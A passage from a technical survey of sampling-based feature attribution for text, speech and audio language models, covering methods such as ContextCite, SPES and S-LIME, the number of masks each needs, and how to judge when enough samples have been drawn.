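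To avoid sampling for each new text, Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict the attributions from permutation sampling. It took less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples. On reviews, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from permutation sampling, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. On sentence pairs, its correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP. The comparison may favour the trained model, because it learned from the same kind of attributions used as the reference.

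About 5,000 training reviews were enough for an explainer to perform well. Computing their attributions at 184 seconds each would take about 255 hours, in which KernelSHAP could produce about 27,500 explanations with 2,000 samples each. A trained explainer always gives the same attributions for the same input, but they aren't necessarily accurate. The outputs of explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of only about 0.77.

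Noisy explanations can still be useful when a researcher wants an average over many prompts. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses KernelSHAP to measure the effects of 100 adjectives on five language models, with only 200 subsets for each of 285 questions. Two subsets per adjective would give an unstable explanation of any one question, but averaging over the questions cancels much of the noise. The largest effects were clear, while estimates of moderate effects remained noisy. The main experiment still took 57,000 evaluations per model, and the whole study took about 1.4 million.

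### Grouping tokens

Using larger features reduces the number of masks needed for text, as it does for images. At 20 tokens per sentence, the 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences, so 1,000 masks provide 20 per sentence instead of one per token. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences and limits the number of masks to 2^d or 1,000, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of sentences. Since 15 sentences have 32,768 subsets, every such prompt gets 1,000 masks, or at least 41 per sentence.

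Grouping assumes that neighbouring words work together or carry similar information. That assumption fails for a sentence such as "The food was superb but the service was dreadful". The two halves push a review classifier in opposite directions, so the sentence as a whole may get an attribution near zero.

Some explainers, such as the MExGen method that Pan and colleagues describe, start with large units of text and then examine smaller ones. But if MExGen splits only the units with large attributions, it will skip the restaurant sentence and never examine the words "superb" and "dreadful".

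### Sparse regression with ContextCite

Often only a few sentences in a long context affect a given statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a sentence relevant if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and they found few such sentences even in long contexts. Their method, ContextCite, takes advantage of this sparsity:

1. Remove each sentence of the context with probability one half.
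2. Compute the probability p of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear surrogate with LASSO, a form of regression that favours coefficients of zero.

With $y_k$ as the log-odds for mask k, LASSO in effect minimises

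$$\sum_k \left[u(S_k) - y_k\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on non-zero coefficients. When there are fewer masks than sentences, the penalty selects a solution that uses few sentences. If k of the d sentences are relevant, theory suggests that a number of masks of order k log d is enough.

The logarithm is easiest to understand when only one of 98 sentences matters and there is no noise. The score is high exactly when that sentence is visible. Any other sentence fits this pattern in only half of the masks on average, so each mask rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After seven masks, fewer than one wrong candidate is left on average, and doubling the number of sentences adds only one more mask.

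Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell when they removed the highest-ranked sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite did at least as well as hiding each sentence once, and using up to 256 masks could improve it further. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction first in more than 95% of cases. Finding a planted instruction is easy for a sparse method because a single sentence changes the answer.

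ContextCite was less accurate with words as features than with sentences. A statement may depend on many individual words, and words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

The linear surrogate fails when several sentences repeat the same fact. Suppose six sentences each state the fact needed for the answer. A random mask hides all six with probability 1/64, so there is a 60% chance that none of 32 masks does. If none does, the probability of the answer barely changes across the masks, and all six sentences get attributions near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on a few masks left out of the fit, but those masks would rarely hide all six sentences either.

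Another failure comes from keeping the answer fixed. If the answer gives a person's year of birth and then their age, the model can compute the age from the year. Removing the source sentence for the year then has little effect on the probability of the age, although the age ultimately depends on that sentence.

### Choosing the next mask with a bandit

ContextCite chooses its masks without looking at earlier scores. Pan and colleagues use the scores to choose each new mask, with a method designed for multi-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts, trying new machines without neglecting the best one so far. In their explainer, CAMAB, each passage is a machine:

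1. Start with a normal distribution for the weight of each passage, centred on zero.
2. Draw a random set of weights from the current distributions.
3. Show the passages with positive weights and score the original answer.
4. Update the distributions with a linear model, then return to step 2.

CAMAB therefore spends more evaluations on passages that seem to support the answer, but it can still sample uncertain ones. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each figure is the drop in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after removing the three highest-ranked sentences, so higher is better.

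| Evaluations | CAMAB | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

CAMAB did slightly better with 40 evaluations than KernelSHAP with 60, but KernelSHAP was ahead at 100. In a separate test with 40 evaluations, people had marked CAMAB's top sentence as a supporting fact in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for KernelSHAP's.

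CAMAB's advantage may not come entirely from its choice of masks. HotpotQA contexts average about 42 sentences, so KernelSHAP with 20 evaluations usually has fewer evaluations than weights to estimate. CAMAB's prior distributions keep its weights close to zero when there is little data, which would also help with random masks. Pan and colleagues did not compare CAMAB with the same linear model fitted to random masks.

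The method assumes that the passages' effects roughly add up and that early scores are a good guide. It can fail if two passages are useful only together, for example when the reader needs one to learn that the winner wrote a certain novel and the other to learn who wrote that novel. If each early mask includes only one of them, both may look useless, and CAMAB will then rarely include them together. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution, and that methods with broader sampling may do better when the budget is large.

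### Sparse interactions with ProxySPEX

A linear surrogate can't represent such a pair, no matter how many masks it uses. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores of random masks, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees, in the same form as OddSHAP's terms. About 200 terms were enough for movie reviews and image captions.

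The method assumes that few interactions matter and that they are hierarchical. If three features have an important interaction, the pairs and single features among them usually have important effects too. In tests on reviews and captions, removing one feature from an important interaction left another important interaction more than 80% of the time. Trees are good at finding this structure because they can split on one feature first and add the others later.

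Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times d log₂ d masks. With 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks. SPEX, an earlier method that doesn't use the hierarchy, needs about 20,000. The 1,000-token prompt would need about 560 to 2,300 masks with sentences as features, and about 20,000 to 80,000 with tokens as features. At 0.055 seconds per mask, the token version would take 18 to 73 minutes.

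The tests covered reviews of 256 to 512 words with DistilBERT, question answering with Llama models, and captioned images. The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the scores of new masks about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, whose predictions stopped improving as the number of masks grew.

Interactions without a hierarchy are much harder for trees to find. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions to reverse the answer. The original answer is likely when both are visible or both are hidden, and unlikely when only one is visible. Over random masks, the average score is the same whether either instruction is visible or hidden. Splitting on either one therefore brings no immediate improvement, and the trees may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation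 with interactions among five features and no smaller effects.

### Explaining a large model with a smaller one

RoPE-LIME reduces the cost of each evaluation by running the masked prompts on a different model. In the experiments of Picov and Goru, the closed model gpt-4o-mini answers the question once. Qwen-8B, a smaller model that they run themselves, then scores that same answer for each masked prompt. A linear regression turns the scores into attributions, giving more weight to masked prompts whose embeddings are closer to the original prompt's.

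Picov and Goru marked by hand the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. With 60 masks each, RoPE-LIME matched these labels better than gSMILE, a similar explainer that calls gpt-4o-mini for every mask. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.51 for RoPE-LIME and 0.37 for gSMILE. But an explanation that matches human labels may still not describe the large model.

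RoPE-LIME assumes that the large and small models rely on the same parts of the prompt. If the large model can produce a fact from its training but the small model can produce it only from a passage in the prompt, the attributions will credit a passage that the large model didn't need.

RoPE-LIME also has a rule for the number of masks, N = c log K, which relies on related sentences carrying overlapping information. Both c and K depend on the number of features, d, and c grows at least as fast as the square root of d in every setting Picov and Goru tested. The number of masks therefore grows much faster than a logarithm, although they describe the growth as logarithmic. For questions with 11 sentences, the best setting gives about 21 masks if the logarithm is natural, while hiding each sentence once takes 11. For questions of about this length, RoPE-LIME's F1 score against the labelled supporting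 facts was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for hiding one sentence at a time, but part of the gain may come from the extra masks.

The test included only 24 questions with 12 or more sentences, too few to show whether the rule works for long prompts. The best setting for that group would give the 50-sentence prompt about 167 masks, five times as many as ContextCite's 32. The assumption of overlapping information would fail on a list of unrelated facts, such as a price list, where knowing one line doesn't help predict the next.

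## Speech and audio

Models that transcribe or translate speech usually work from a spectrogram. The models that Fucci and colleagues explain receive the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, so five seconds of speech become 40,000 numbers.

Grouping these numbers into patches still leaves thousands of features. Recordings also vary in length, so a fixed number of patches gives less detail for a long clip than for a short one. The output is a sequence of tokens, and each token needs its own explanation because it depends on both the audio and the tokens before it.

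### How SPES explains each token

SPES, the method of Fucci and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches with SLIC, a clustering algorithm that groups neighbouring elements with similar energy. The patches follow the shapes of sounds, such as the bands of energy that distinguish vowels. SLIC runs at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. At the middle scale, a patch has 16 elements on average.
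2. Create 20,000 masks that hide each patch with probability 0.5. Hidden elements become zero, which is the recording's mean energy after normalisation. The models saw similar blanks during training.
3. Run the model on each masked spectrogram with the earlier output tokens unchanged, and measure how far its probabilities for the next token move from the original ones.
4. For each element of the spectrogram, average this measure over the masks that hid the element.
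5. Do the same for the earlier output tokens, using 2,000 masks that hide each token with probability 0.4 and leave the audio intact.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the original probability of token y and Q(y) is its probability with the masked input, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a recogniser gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "go" 0.1, and a mask swaps the last two probabilities. The probability of "so" hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/3), or about 0.22. The mask has therefore removed something that helped the model distinguish "no" from "go". Replacing the divergence with the change in the chosen token's probability worsened the results more than any other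 simplification Fucci and colleagues tried. The deletion score for speech recognition, where higher is better, fell from 92.54 to 87.44, compared with 90.73 when a regular grid replaced the clustered patches.

Step 4 divides by the actual number of masks that hid the element, which avoids the noise that expected counts add to RISE's image maps. Because step 3 keeps the earlier tokens fixed, one run of the model can provide the probabilities for every position in the transcript. The same 20,000 masks can therefore be used to make a separate map for each token.

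Hiding audio and earlier text tokens in the same masks worked much worse than hiding them separately, with average deletion scores of 72.1 and 94.5 over nine settings. Fucci and colleagues suggest that the joint masks hide each of the few text tokens so often that the audio map becomes blurred.

### Patch size and the number of masks

The deletion test removes audio from a whole sentence, so SPES first puts the maps of all its tokens on a common scale and averages them. The table shows the areas under the deletion curves.

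| Features | Masks | Recognition (higher is better) | English to German (lower is better) | English to Spanish (lower is better) | Estimated signal-to-noise ratio, five-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine patches (400 to 600 per second) | 20,000 | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 2.8 |
| Fine patches | 1,000 | 75.22 | 6.84 | 7.41 | 0.6 |
| Coarse patches (20 to 60 per second) | 1,000 | 79.71 | 5.14 | 6.10 | 2.2 |
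| Single elements | 20,000 | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 | 0.7 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the earlier calculation for additive scores, in which the ratio is √(m/d) for m masks and d features. It uses the middle patch size.

Only the number of masks differs between the first two rows, so the 17-point loss in recognition comes entirely from sampling error. With 1,000 masks, coarse patches did better than fine ones on all three tasks. The estimated ratio for coarse patches is close to that for fine patches with 20,000 masks, but the coarse score is 13 points lower. Most of that gap probably comes from lost detail, because removing a coarse patch of about 200 elements deletes unimportant elements along with important ones.

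Fucci and colleagues also measured how compact the maps were by calculating the share of elements above an importance threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. For recognition, this share was 30% for fine patches with 20,000 masks, 40% for fine patches with 1,000 masks, and 27% for coarse patches with 1,000 masks. Noise can make a map look less compact by giving irrelevant elements middling scores.

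Dividing a recording into more patches did not always help, even with 20,000 masks. In a validation test by Fucci and colleagues on 130 recordings of 5 to 10 seconds, the deletion score was 94.56 with 1,000 to 2,000 patches per recording, 95.37 with 2,000 to 3,000 and 94.24 with 3,000 to 4,000. With fewer masks, the best patches would presumably be larger.

### The cap for long recordings

SPES increases the number of patches with the length of the recording, but only up to a limit. With φ patches per second and a limit of τ seconds, the number of patches is

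$$d = \phi \times \min(\text{length}, \tau)$$

The limit is 7.5 seconds for recognition and 5 seconds for translation. In recognition, a 30-second recording therefore gets the same number of patches as a 7.5-second one, and each patch is four times as large.

Fucci and colleagues added the limit after comparing an uncapped version with one that always used 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 patches at its three scales. The uncapped version did better on recordings of up to 20 seconds, but its score fell steadily with length. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, the fixed version scored 7.49 points higher. The capped version beat the fixed one at every length.

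Fucci and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of possible combinations, of which 20,000 masks explore too few. This can't be the main reason, because the fixed version works well even though 20,000 masks cover practically none of its combinations either. At the middle scale, a 30-second recording has 15,000 patches and about 10^4515 combinations without the cap, compared with 2,500 patches and about 10^752 combinations in the fixed version.

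A lower signal-to-noise ratio fits the results better. The uncapped version keeps patches the same size, so a patch's effect on the words spoken at that moment should not depend much on the length of the recording. But the deletion test adds up the maps of all the tokens. In a recording six times as long, about six times as many maps contribute sampling errors, while each patch still matters to only a few tokens. If the errors are independent, their sum grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 2.8 at five seconds to 1.2 at 30. The fixed version keeps the ratio at 2.8 because its patches become six times as large.

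Using more masks would help distinguish between the two explanations. If noise is the problem, six times as many masks, or 120,000, should restore the uncapped version's accuracy on 30-second recordings, whereas no feasible number would help if the number of combinations were the problem. The test would be slow, because the time SPES needs for a fixed number of masks already grows with the square of the recording's length. Six times the length and six times the masks would take about 216 times as long, so the cap is sensible under either explanation.

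### Bubble Noise and the cost of a mask

An older method, Bubble Noise, adds white noise to speech, with weaker noise inside randomly placed ovals, or bubbles. In *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, Trinh and Mandel (2020) made 1,000 noisy versions of each of 100 sentences and recorded whether the recogniser still got each word right. For each word, they correlated this result with how audible each point of the spectrogram had been. A point counts as important if the correlation is positive and statistically significant.

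The significance threshold has to be strict because there are so many points. With Trinh and Mandel's settings, a three-second sentence has about 96,000, and about 2,400 of these would appear important by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. They got their best maps with a threshold of about 5 × 10^-8. With 1,000 versions, only correlations above about 0.17 meet that threshold, but with 4,000, correlations of about 0.09 would be enough. The highlighted area therefore tends to grow with the number of versions, whereas an averaged attribution settles at a fixed value.

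Trinh and Mandel compared these Bubble Noise maps with a simpler rule that keeps the loudest parts of each word. When noise covered the 89% of speech energy that each method ranked lowest, the recogniser still identified 29% of the target words with Bubble Noise and 22% with the simpler rule.

Fucci and colleagues improved Bubble Noise by using KL divergence instead of the yes-or-no result, but their version still scored only 65.02 for recognition with 1,000 masks. For the same number of masks, the validation score fell from 69.40 with 10 large bubbles per second to 56.97 with 115 small ones, as the signal-to-noise argument predicts.

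Explaining a recording took about as long with 1,000 Bubble Noise masks as with 20,000 SPES masks, so the number of masks is a poor way to compare the two methods' running times. For about the same running time, SPES had a recognition score 27.5 points higher than Bubble Noise. When both methods used 1,000 masks, SPES scored 10 points higher with fine patches and 15 points higher with coarse ones.

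### Why one word and not another

Researchers have since used SPES to study what speech models rely on in their input. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) keeps the highest-scoring 3% of spectrogram elements for each token, a cut-off chosen by inspecting the scores, and examines which acoustic cues they contain. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses SPES to assess whether a model's attention weights explain its output. The SPES map serves as the reference in this comparison, and its sampling noise limits how closely even a perfect explanation could match it.

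Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, ask why a translation model chose one word over another. An English speaker who says "I am curious" can become "curiosa" (feminine) or "curioso" (masculine) in Italian, and the model may use the speaker's voice to decide. Conti and colleagues kept SPES's 20,000 masks and its masking probability of 0.5 but changed the score. If p is the probability of the chosen word and q that of the alternative, their score is the drop in

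$$\frac{p}{p + q}$$

when the mask hides part of the audio.

The more common choice is to subtract the drop in q from the drop in p. Suppose p is 0.80 and q is 0.02, and a mask halves both. The common score is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39, which suggests that the hidden audio was important for the choice of gender. The new score is zero because the ratio of p to q is unchanged. In English-to-French translation, maps made with the common score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps that ignored the alternative, compared with 0.33 for the new score.

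Removing the 5% of audio that the new score ranked highest switched more than 70% of feminine words to masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. Only about 30% of masculine words switched to feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default, in which case there would be no masculine cue to remove.

### Whole words as audio features

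Speech with only a few words can have very few features. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) use a speech recogniser to find where each word starts and ends. They then silence one word at a time and measure the drop in the classifier's probability for its answer.

The table shows their result for the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The classifier names an action, an object and a location.

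| Classifier's answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The expected word has the highest score in each row. The word "the" scores 0.260 for the action, more than "turn", although it doesn't indicate whether to increase or decrease the heat. The sudden silence in the middle of the command may have affected the classifier's output, or the recording of "the" may include part of the neighbouring "up".

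This explanation needed only six evaluations, one of the intact recording and one with each word silenced. Silencing one word at a time can miss redundant words, as in the earlier film-review example. But five words have only 32 subsets, so it would be easy to evaluate them all and get exact Shapley values.

Across three datasets, Pastor and colleagues found that their rankings were much better than random ones. On the commands, silencing the highest-ranked words lowered the probability of the action by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.29 for random rankings.

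### Agreement between separately trained models

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether attributions stay the same when the model is retrained. They trained nine copies of a speech classifier for each of three tasks (identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender and the meaning of a spoken command), changing only the random seed. All the copies were at least 98% accurate and almost always agreed with each other. They then compared the top 20% of features between copies. Random rankings would share about 20% of these features.

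Most combinations of task and method had an overlap below 60%. LIME, which hid spans of 10 milliseconds, was barely above chance in most cases. A three-second command has 300 such spans, and hiding one changes very little. Shen and colleagues likewise attribute the low agreement to the very small and noisy effects of fine, redundant features.

Sampling error can't explain all of the disagreement between copies. Two of the four tested methods use gradients and a third hides one span at a time, so these three don't depend on random masks, but their overlap was still mostly below 60%. The copies may also have learned to rely on different parts of the recording. Rerunning LIME on a single copy would show how much of LIME's disagreement comes from sampling.

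Agreement was much higher only when whole words were hidden and the task was to understand a command. This held both for LIME and for hiding one word at a time. Combining the scores of short spans into word scores did not have the same benefit. If hiding any single span of "bedroom" leaves the word recognisable, every span gets a score near zero and their sum is also near zero, even though hiding the whole word removes the information.

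Using whole words as features did not make attributions consistently reliable for identifying speakers or their gender. A voice is recognisable throughout a recording, so hiding one word leaves plenty of evidence, and different copies of the model can rely on different parts of that evidence.

### No replacement sound is neutral

In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026), García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues studied three baselines (replacements for hidden sound) in three sound classifiers. They applied 9,600 masks to each of 1,100 clips for every combination of classifier and baseline, about 95 million masked inputs in all.

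They first replaced the entire clip with zeros, which two of the classifiers labelled silence and the third labelled music. When they instead held every frequency at its average level, one classifier labelled 857 of the 1,100 clips mains hum. When they used random noise, the same classifier labelled 969 white noise. Shapley values measure the change in a classifier's output from this fully hidden input, so they partly explain why the clip sounds different from silence, hum or noise.

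García-Peguinho and colleagues then looked at partly masked clips. Each classifier scores 527 kinds of sound, so its output is a point in 527-dimensional space. They drew a line from the output for the fully hidden clip to the output for the original and measured how far the outputs for the partly masked clips were from it. Between 41% and 77% of the movement was at right angles to the line. They treat this movement as an effect of the replacement, which an explainer does not detect when it tracks only one class.

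The percentages alone don't prove that the replacement is at fault. Suppose a clip contains a dog and a person speaking, and each sound raises only its own class's score by 1. The line then runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Revealing only the dog gives (1, 0), and 71% of that movement is at right angles to the line, even though the replacement had no effect. The direction of the movement is stronger evidence. For some combinations of classifier and replacement, it was similar across many clips, regardless of how much of each clip was visible.

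A classifier whose training included blanked-out spectrograms also reacted less erratically to zeros than the same type of classifier trained without them. This supports Fucci and colleagues' decision to hide patches in the same way as during their models' training. As with images, using more masks does not remove the replacement's influence.

### Language models that listen

Some language models accept audio in the prompt and answer questions about it. Explainers for these models mostly divide the audio into a few large time windows. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 10, 20 and 50 windows per 10-second clip and chose 20, each half a second long. To estimate Shapley values, it draws five random orders of the windows and, for each order, hides the windows one at a time and then restores them. This takes 200 evaluations per answer, about 1% as many as SPES uses.

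They used these estimates to test whether models base their answers on the right sounds. An answer passes if the relevant sound receives more attribution per second than the clip as a whole. Attributions that were pure noise would pass about half the time, so averages over many clips are more trustworthy than the result for one clip. They found that most wrong answers came from models that had located the relevant sound but failed to use it correctly.

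In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid one-second units of audio and measured how much more an answer's log-probability fell when they hid the highest-ranked 20% of units than when they hid random ones. Ranking the units by hiding one at a time took 17 extra runs per question on average and gave a difference of 0.100 per token. ContextCite, the sparse regression method for text, took 28 runs and gave 0.099. With so few features, hiding random combinations brought no gain over hiding units one at a time on this test. Their own method uses the attention weights from when the model writes the answer, so it needs no extra runs, and it gave 0.077.

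Other researchers measure how much a model relies on sound compared with text or video. In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) calculate the audio share by adding up the absolute Shapley values of all the audio features and dividing by the total for audio and text. They split the audio into as many windows as there are text tokens, so a 10-second clip with 100 tokens has 100-millisecond windows. The more accurate of the two models they tested had an audio share of 23%, compared with 50% for the other.

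*Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) applies the same measure to models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements, using 2,000 sampled subsets. When noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, most models still had an audio share of about 40%, which Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret as a persistent bias towards audio. Two estimators gave similar results. Using fewer subsets made the results more variable, especially in heavy noise.

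Sampling error could account for part of that share. Errors in ordinary Shapley estimates cancel on average, but errors in their absolute values do not, because even a feature with no effect gets a positive value. If there are as many audio features as video features, this pushes the audio share towards 50%. Suppose each audio feature has a true value of 0.2, each video feature has a true value of 0.8, and every estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The true audio share is 20%, but the measured share would be about 44%. Agreement between two estimators doesn't rule this out, because both have the same bias.

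Treating all the audio as one feature and all the video as another avoids sampling altogether. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) does this with four runs of the model: on the original input, with silence in place of the audio, with black frames in place of the video, and with both. The exact Shapley value of the audio is

$$a_{\text{audio}} = \tfrac12\left[v(\text{audio, video}) - v(\text{video})\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(\text{audio}) - v(\emptyset)\right]$$

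This value measures the audio's net effect, so sounds that favour a word and sounds that count against it can cancel out.

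## Deciding how many samples are enough

The number of samples an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A user who only wants to know which feature matters most can stop sampling far earlier than one who needs every attribution to two decimal places.

### Four meanings of "enough"

"Enough" can mean that the attributions are within a stated error of the exact values, that the full ranking is stable, that the top few features are stable, or that the user would make the same decision with the exact values.

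Suppose features A, B, C and D have exact attributions of 0.40, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.12. An explainer estimates them with the difference of means, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so each estimate has a standard error of 1/√m after m evaluations. For simplicity, the errors are normal and independent. (With only four features, evaluating all 16 subsets would be cheaper, but a short list keeps the arithmetic simple.)

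| What has to be right, with 95% probability | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| A is the top feature | about 300 |
| A, B and C are the top three, in any order | about 530 |
| The estimate for D is above 0.05 | about 550 |
| All four attributions are within 0.05 | about 2,500 |
| The full ranking is A, B, C, D | about 13,500 |
| All four attributions are within 0.01 | about 62,000 |

Finding the full ranking takes about 45 times as many evaluations as identifying the top feature, because the attributions of B and C differ by only 0.02. After 400 evaluations, the explainer ranks A first about 98% of the time but gets the whole order right only 54% of the time. If B and C had equal attributions, no number of evaluations would settle their order, and the explanation should report a tie.

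In the third row's example, an auditor might investigate any feature with an attribution above 0.05. D's attribution is far enough above that threshold for 550 evaluations to be sufficient. With a threshold of 0.11, the same decision would take about 27,000 evaluations because D's attribution is closer to the threshold.

General guarantees are little help in deciding how many samples to draw. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's attributions stabilize with enough samples, but its bound on the number needed grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. For 20 superpixels, this factor alone is 1.28 billion, although there are only about a million subsets. Practical methods instead estimate the error from the samples.

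### Confidence intervals from the spread of samples

For permutation sampling, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a pilot sample, such as 100 random orders.
2. For each feature, calculate the mean of its credits and their standard deviation s.
3. Report the mean plus or minus 1.96s/√n, where n is the number of orders. This is an approximate 95% confidence interval.
4. If the interval is too wide, continue to a total of (1.96s/ε)² orders, where ε is the acceptable error.

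With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the total is about 384 orders. The intervals need no extra evaluations, because the pilot orders count towards the final estimate.

To compare two features, the user should calculate the spread of the difference between their credits. In the film-review example, each order gives the full credit to either "dreadful" or "awful", so the difference is always 1 or −1. After 100 orders, the average difference has a standard error of 0.10. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.07 and make the comparison look more certain than it is.

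A regression such as KernelSHAP doesn't produce a separate attribution estimate for each mask, so the user can instead resample the scored masks with replacement, refit the regression many times and measure how much the attributions vary. This takes computing time but no new model evaluations. If the masks came in complementary pairs, the user has to resample whole pairs.

These intervals can be much too narrow if the pilot misses the rare combinations in which a feature matters.

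### Repeated runs with different seeds

A user can check whether any explainer has used enough samples, even if its formula for combining the scores is unknown, by repeating the whole explanation with new random masks and comparing the runs. The measure used to compare them depends on the purpose, and could be the overlap between the top five features. Five runs take five times as many evaluations as one, but the user can report their average, which for an unbiased estimator has a standard error smaller by a factor of √5.

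A few runs can agree by chance. In the example with four features, a run of 400 evaluations correctly ranks B above C about 61% of the time. Two such runs agree on the order about 52% of the time, and when they agree, the order is wrong 29% of the time. Five runs give a rough estimate of the spread, with a typical error of about 35%.

Agreement between runs is also weak evidence of accuracy if all the runs have the same bias. The original version of Owen sampling, with its fixed grid, can converge to the same wrong value in every run. Runs that use the same quasi-random sequence may even evaluate the same masks and so agree perfectly.

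### Comparing a small budget with a much larger one

Chen and colleagues suggest treating an estimate from a much larger sample as a stand-in for the exact values:

1. Explain an input with a small budget m₀.
2. Explain it again with a much larger budget m.
3. Use the distance between the two results as the error at m₀.
4. Use the square-root law to predict the error at other budgets.

They describe the rule as a heuristic but found that it worked well in practice. The rule makes little sense for a single explanation, since a user who has already computed the larger estimate can use that. It is more useful for choosing how many evaluations to use on each of many similar inputs. Testing 20 inputs with 100,000 evaluations each takes 2 million evaluations. If the test shows that 1,000 per input are enough, explaining 10,000 inputs takes 10 million evaluations instead of a billion.

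The larger sample should be independent of the smaller one. If the small sample is the first half of the large one, the distance between their estimates understates the small sample's error by about 29%. If the large sample contains the small one but is ten times its size, the understatement is about 5%.

The rule can fail badly when a regression has too few rows. If there are barely as many useful rows as unknowns, the estimates can be less accurate than those from a run with fewer masks.

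### S-LIME's test for the next feature

LIME often uses LASSO to select a short list of features. LASSO adds features one at a time, choosing the one whose presence correlates most strongly with the part of the scores that the current fit doesn't explain. When two candidates are nearly tied, a new set of masks can change which one enters first, and this can change the rest of the list.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, add a statistical test at each step:

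1. Start with a sample of n masked inputs, such as 1,000.
2. Find the two strongest candidates for the next feature. Call their correlations with the unexplained part c₁ and c₂.
3. Test whether the leader would probably win again with new masks.
4. If it passes, add it and move on to the next feature. If it fails, increase n and start again.
5. Stop when the list is complete. If the required sample exceeds a fixed maximum, run once more at the maximum without testing.

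The leader passes if

$$c_1 - c_2 > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

where s² estimates the variance of a single sample's contribution to the difference, and z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level. The factor of 2 is there because both the current sample and a repeated one contain noise. If the measured gap reaches only z instead of z_α, the new sample size is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

For example, a gap of z = 0.82 with 1,000 samples means trying again with about 4,000.

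Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on the same predictions. They measured the overlap between two lists of top features as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For a cancer classifier, the average overlap of the top five features was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. For two predictions from a sepsis model with 600 features, it was 0.26 and 0.18 with LIME, and 1.00 and 0.78 with S-LIME.

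LIME used 1,000 samples in these experiments, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer model and 100,000 for the sepsis model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from S-LIME's statistical test and how much from the larger samples. S-LIME establishes only the order in which features enter the list, not the accuracy of their attributions. If a run stops because it has reached the maximum number of samples, the remaining feature choices have no statistical support, so users need to know why it stopped.

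### Predicting the remaining samples with BayesLIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed BayesLIME in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*. It gives each LIME attribution a credible interval. A 95% credible interval contains the attribution with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. BayesLIME treats whatever the linear surrogate fails to fit as normally distributed noise. BayesSHAP is the matching version for KernelSHAP.

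BayesLIME can predict how many more samples an explanation needs:

1. Score a small number S of random masks, such as 200.
2. Fit the surrogate and calculate its weighted mean squared error s² and the average weight π̄ of the masks.
3. Choose the acceptable distance W between an attribution and the end of its interval.
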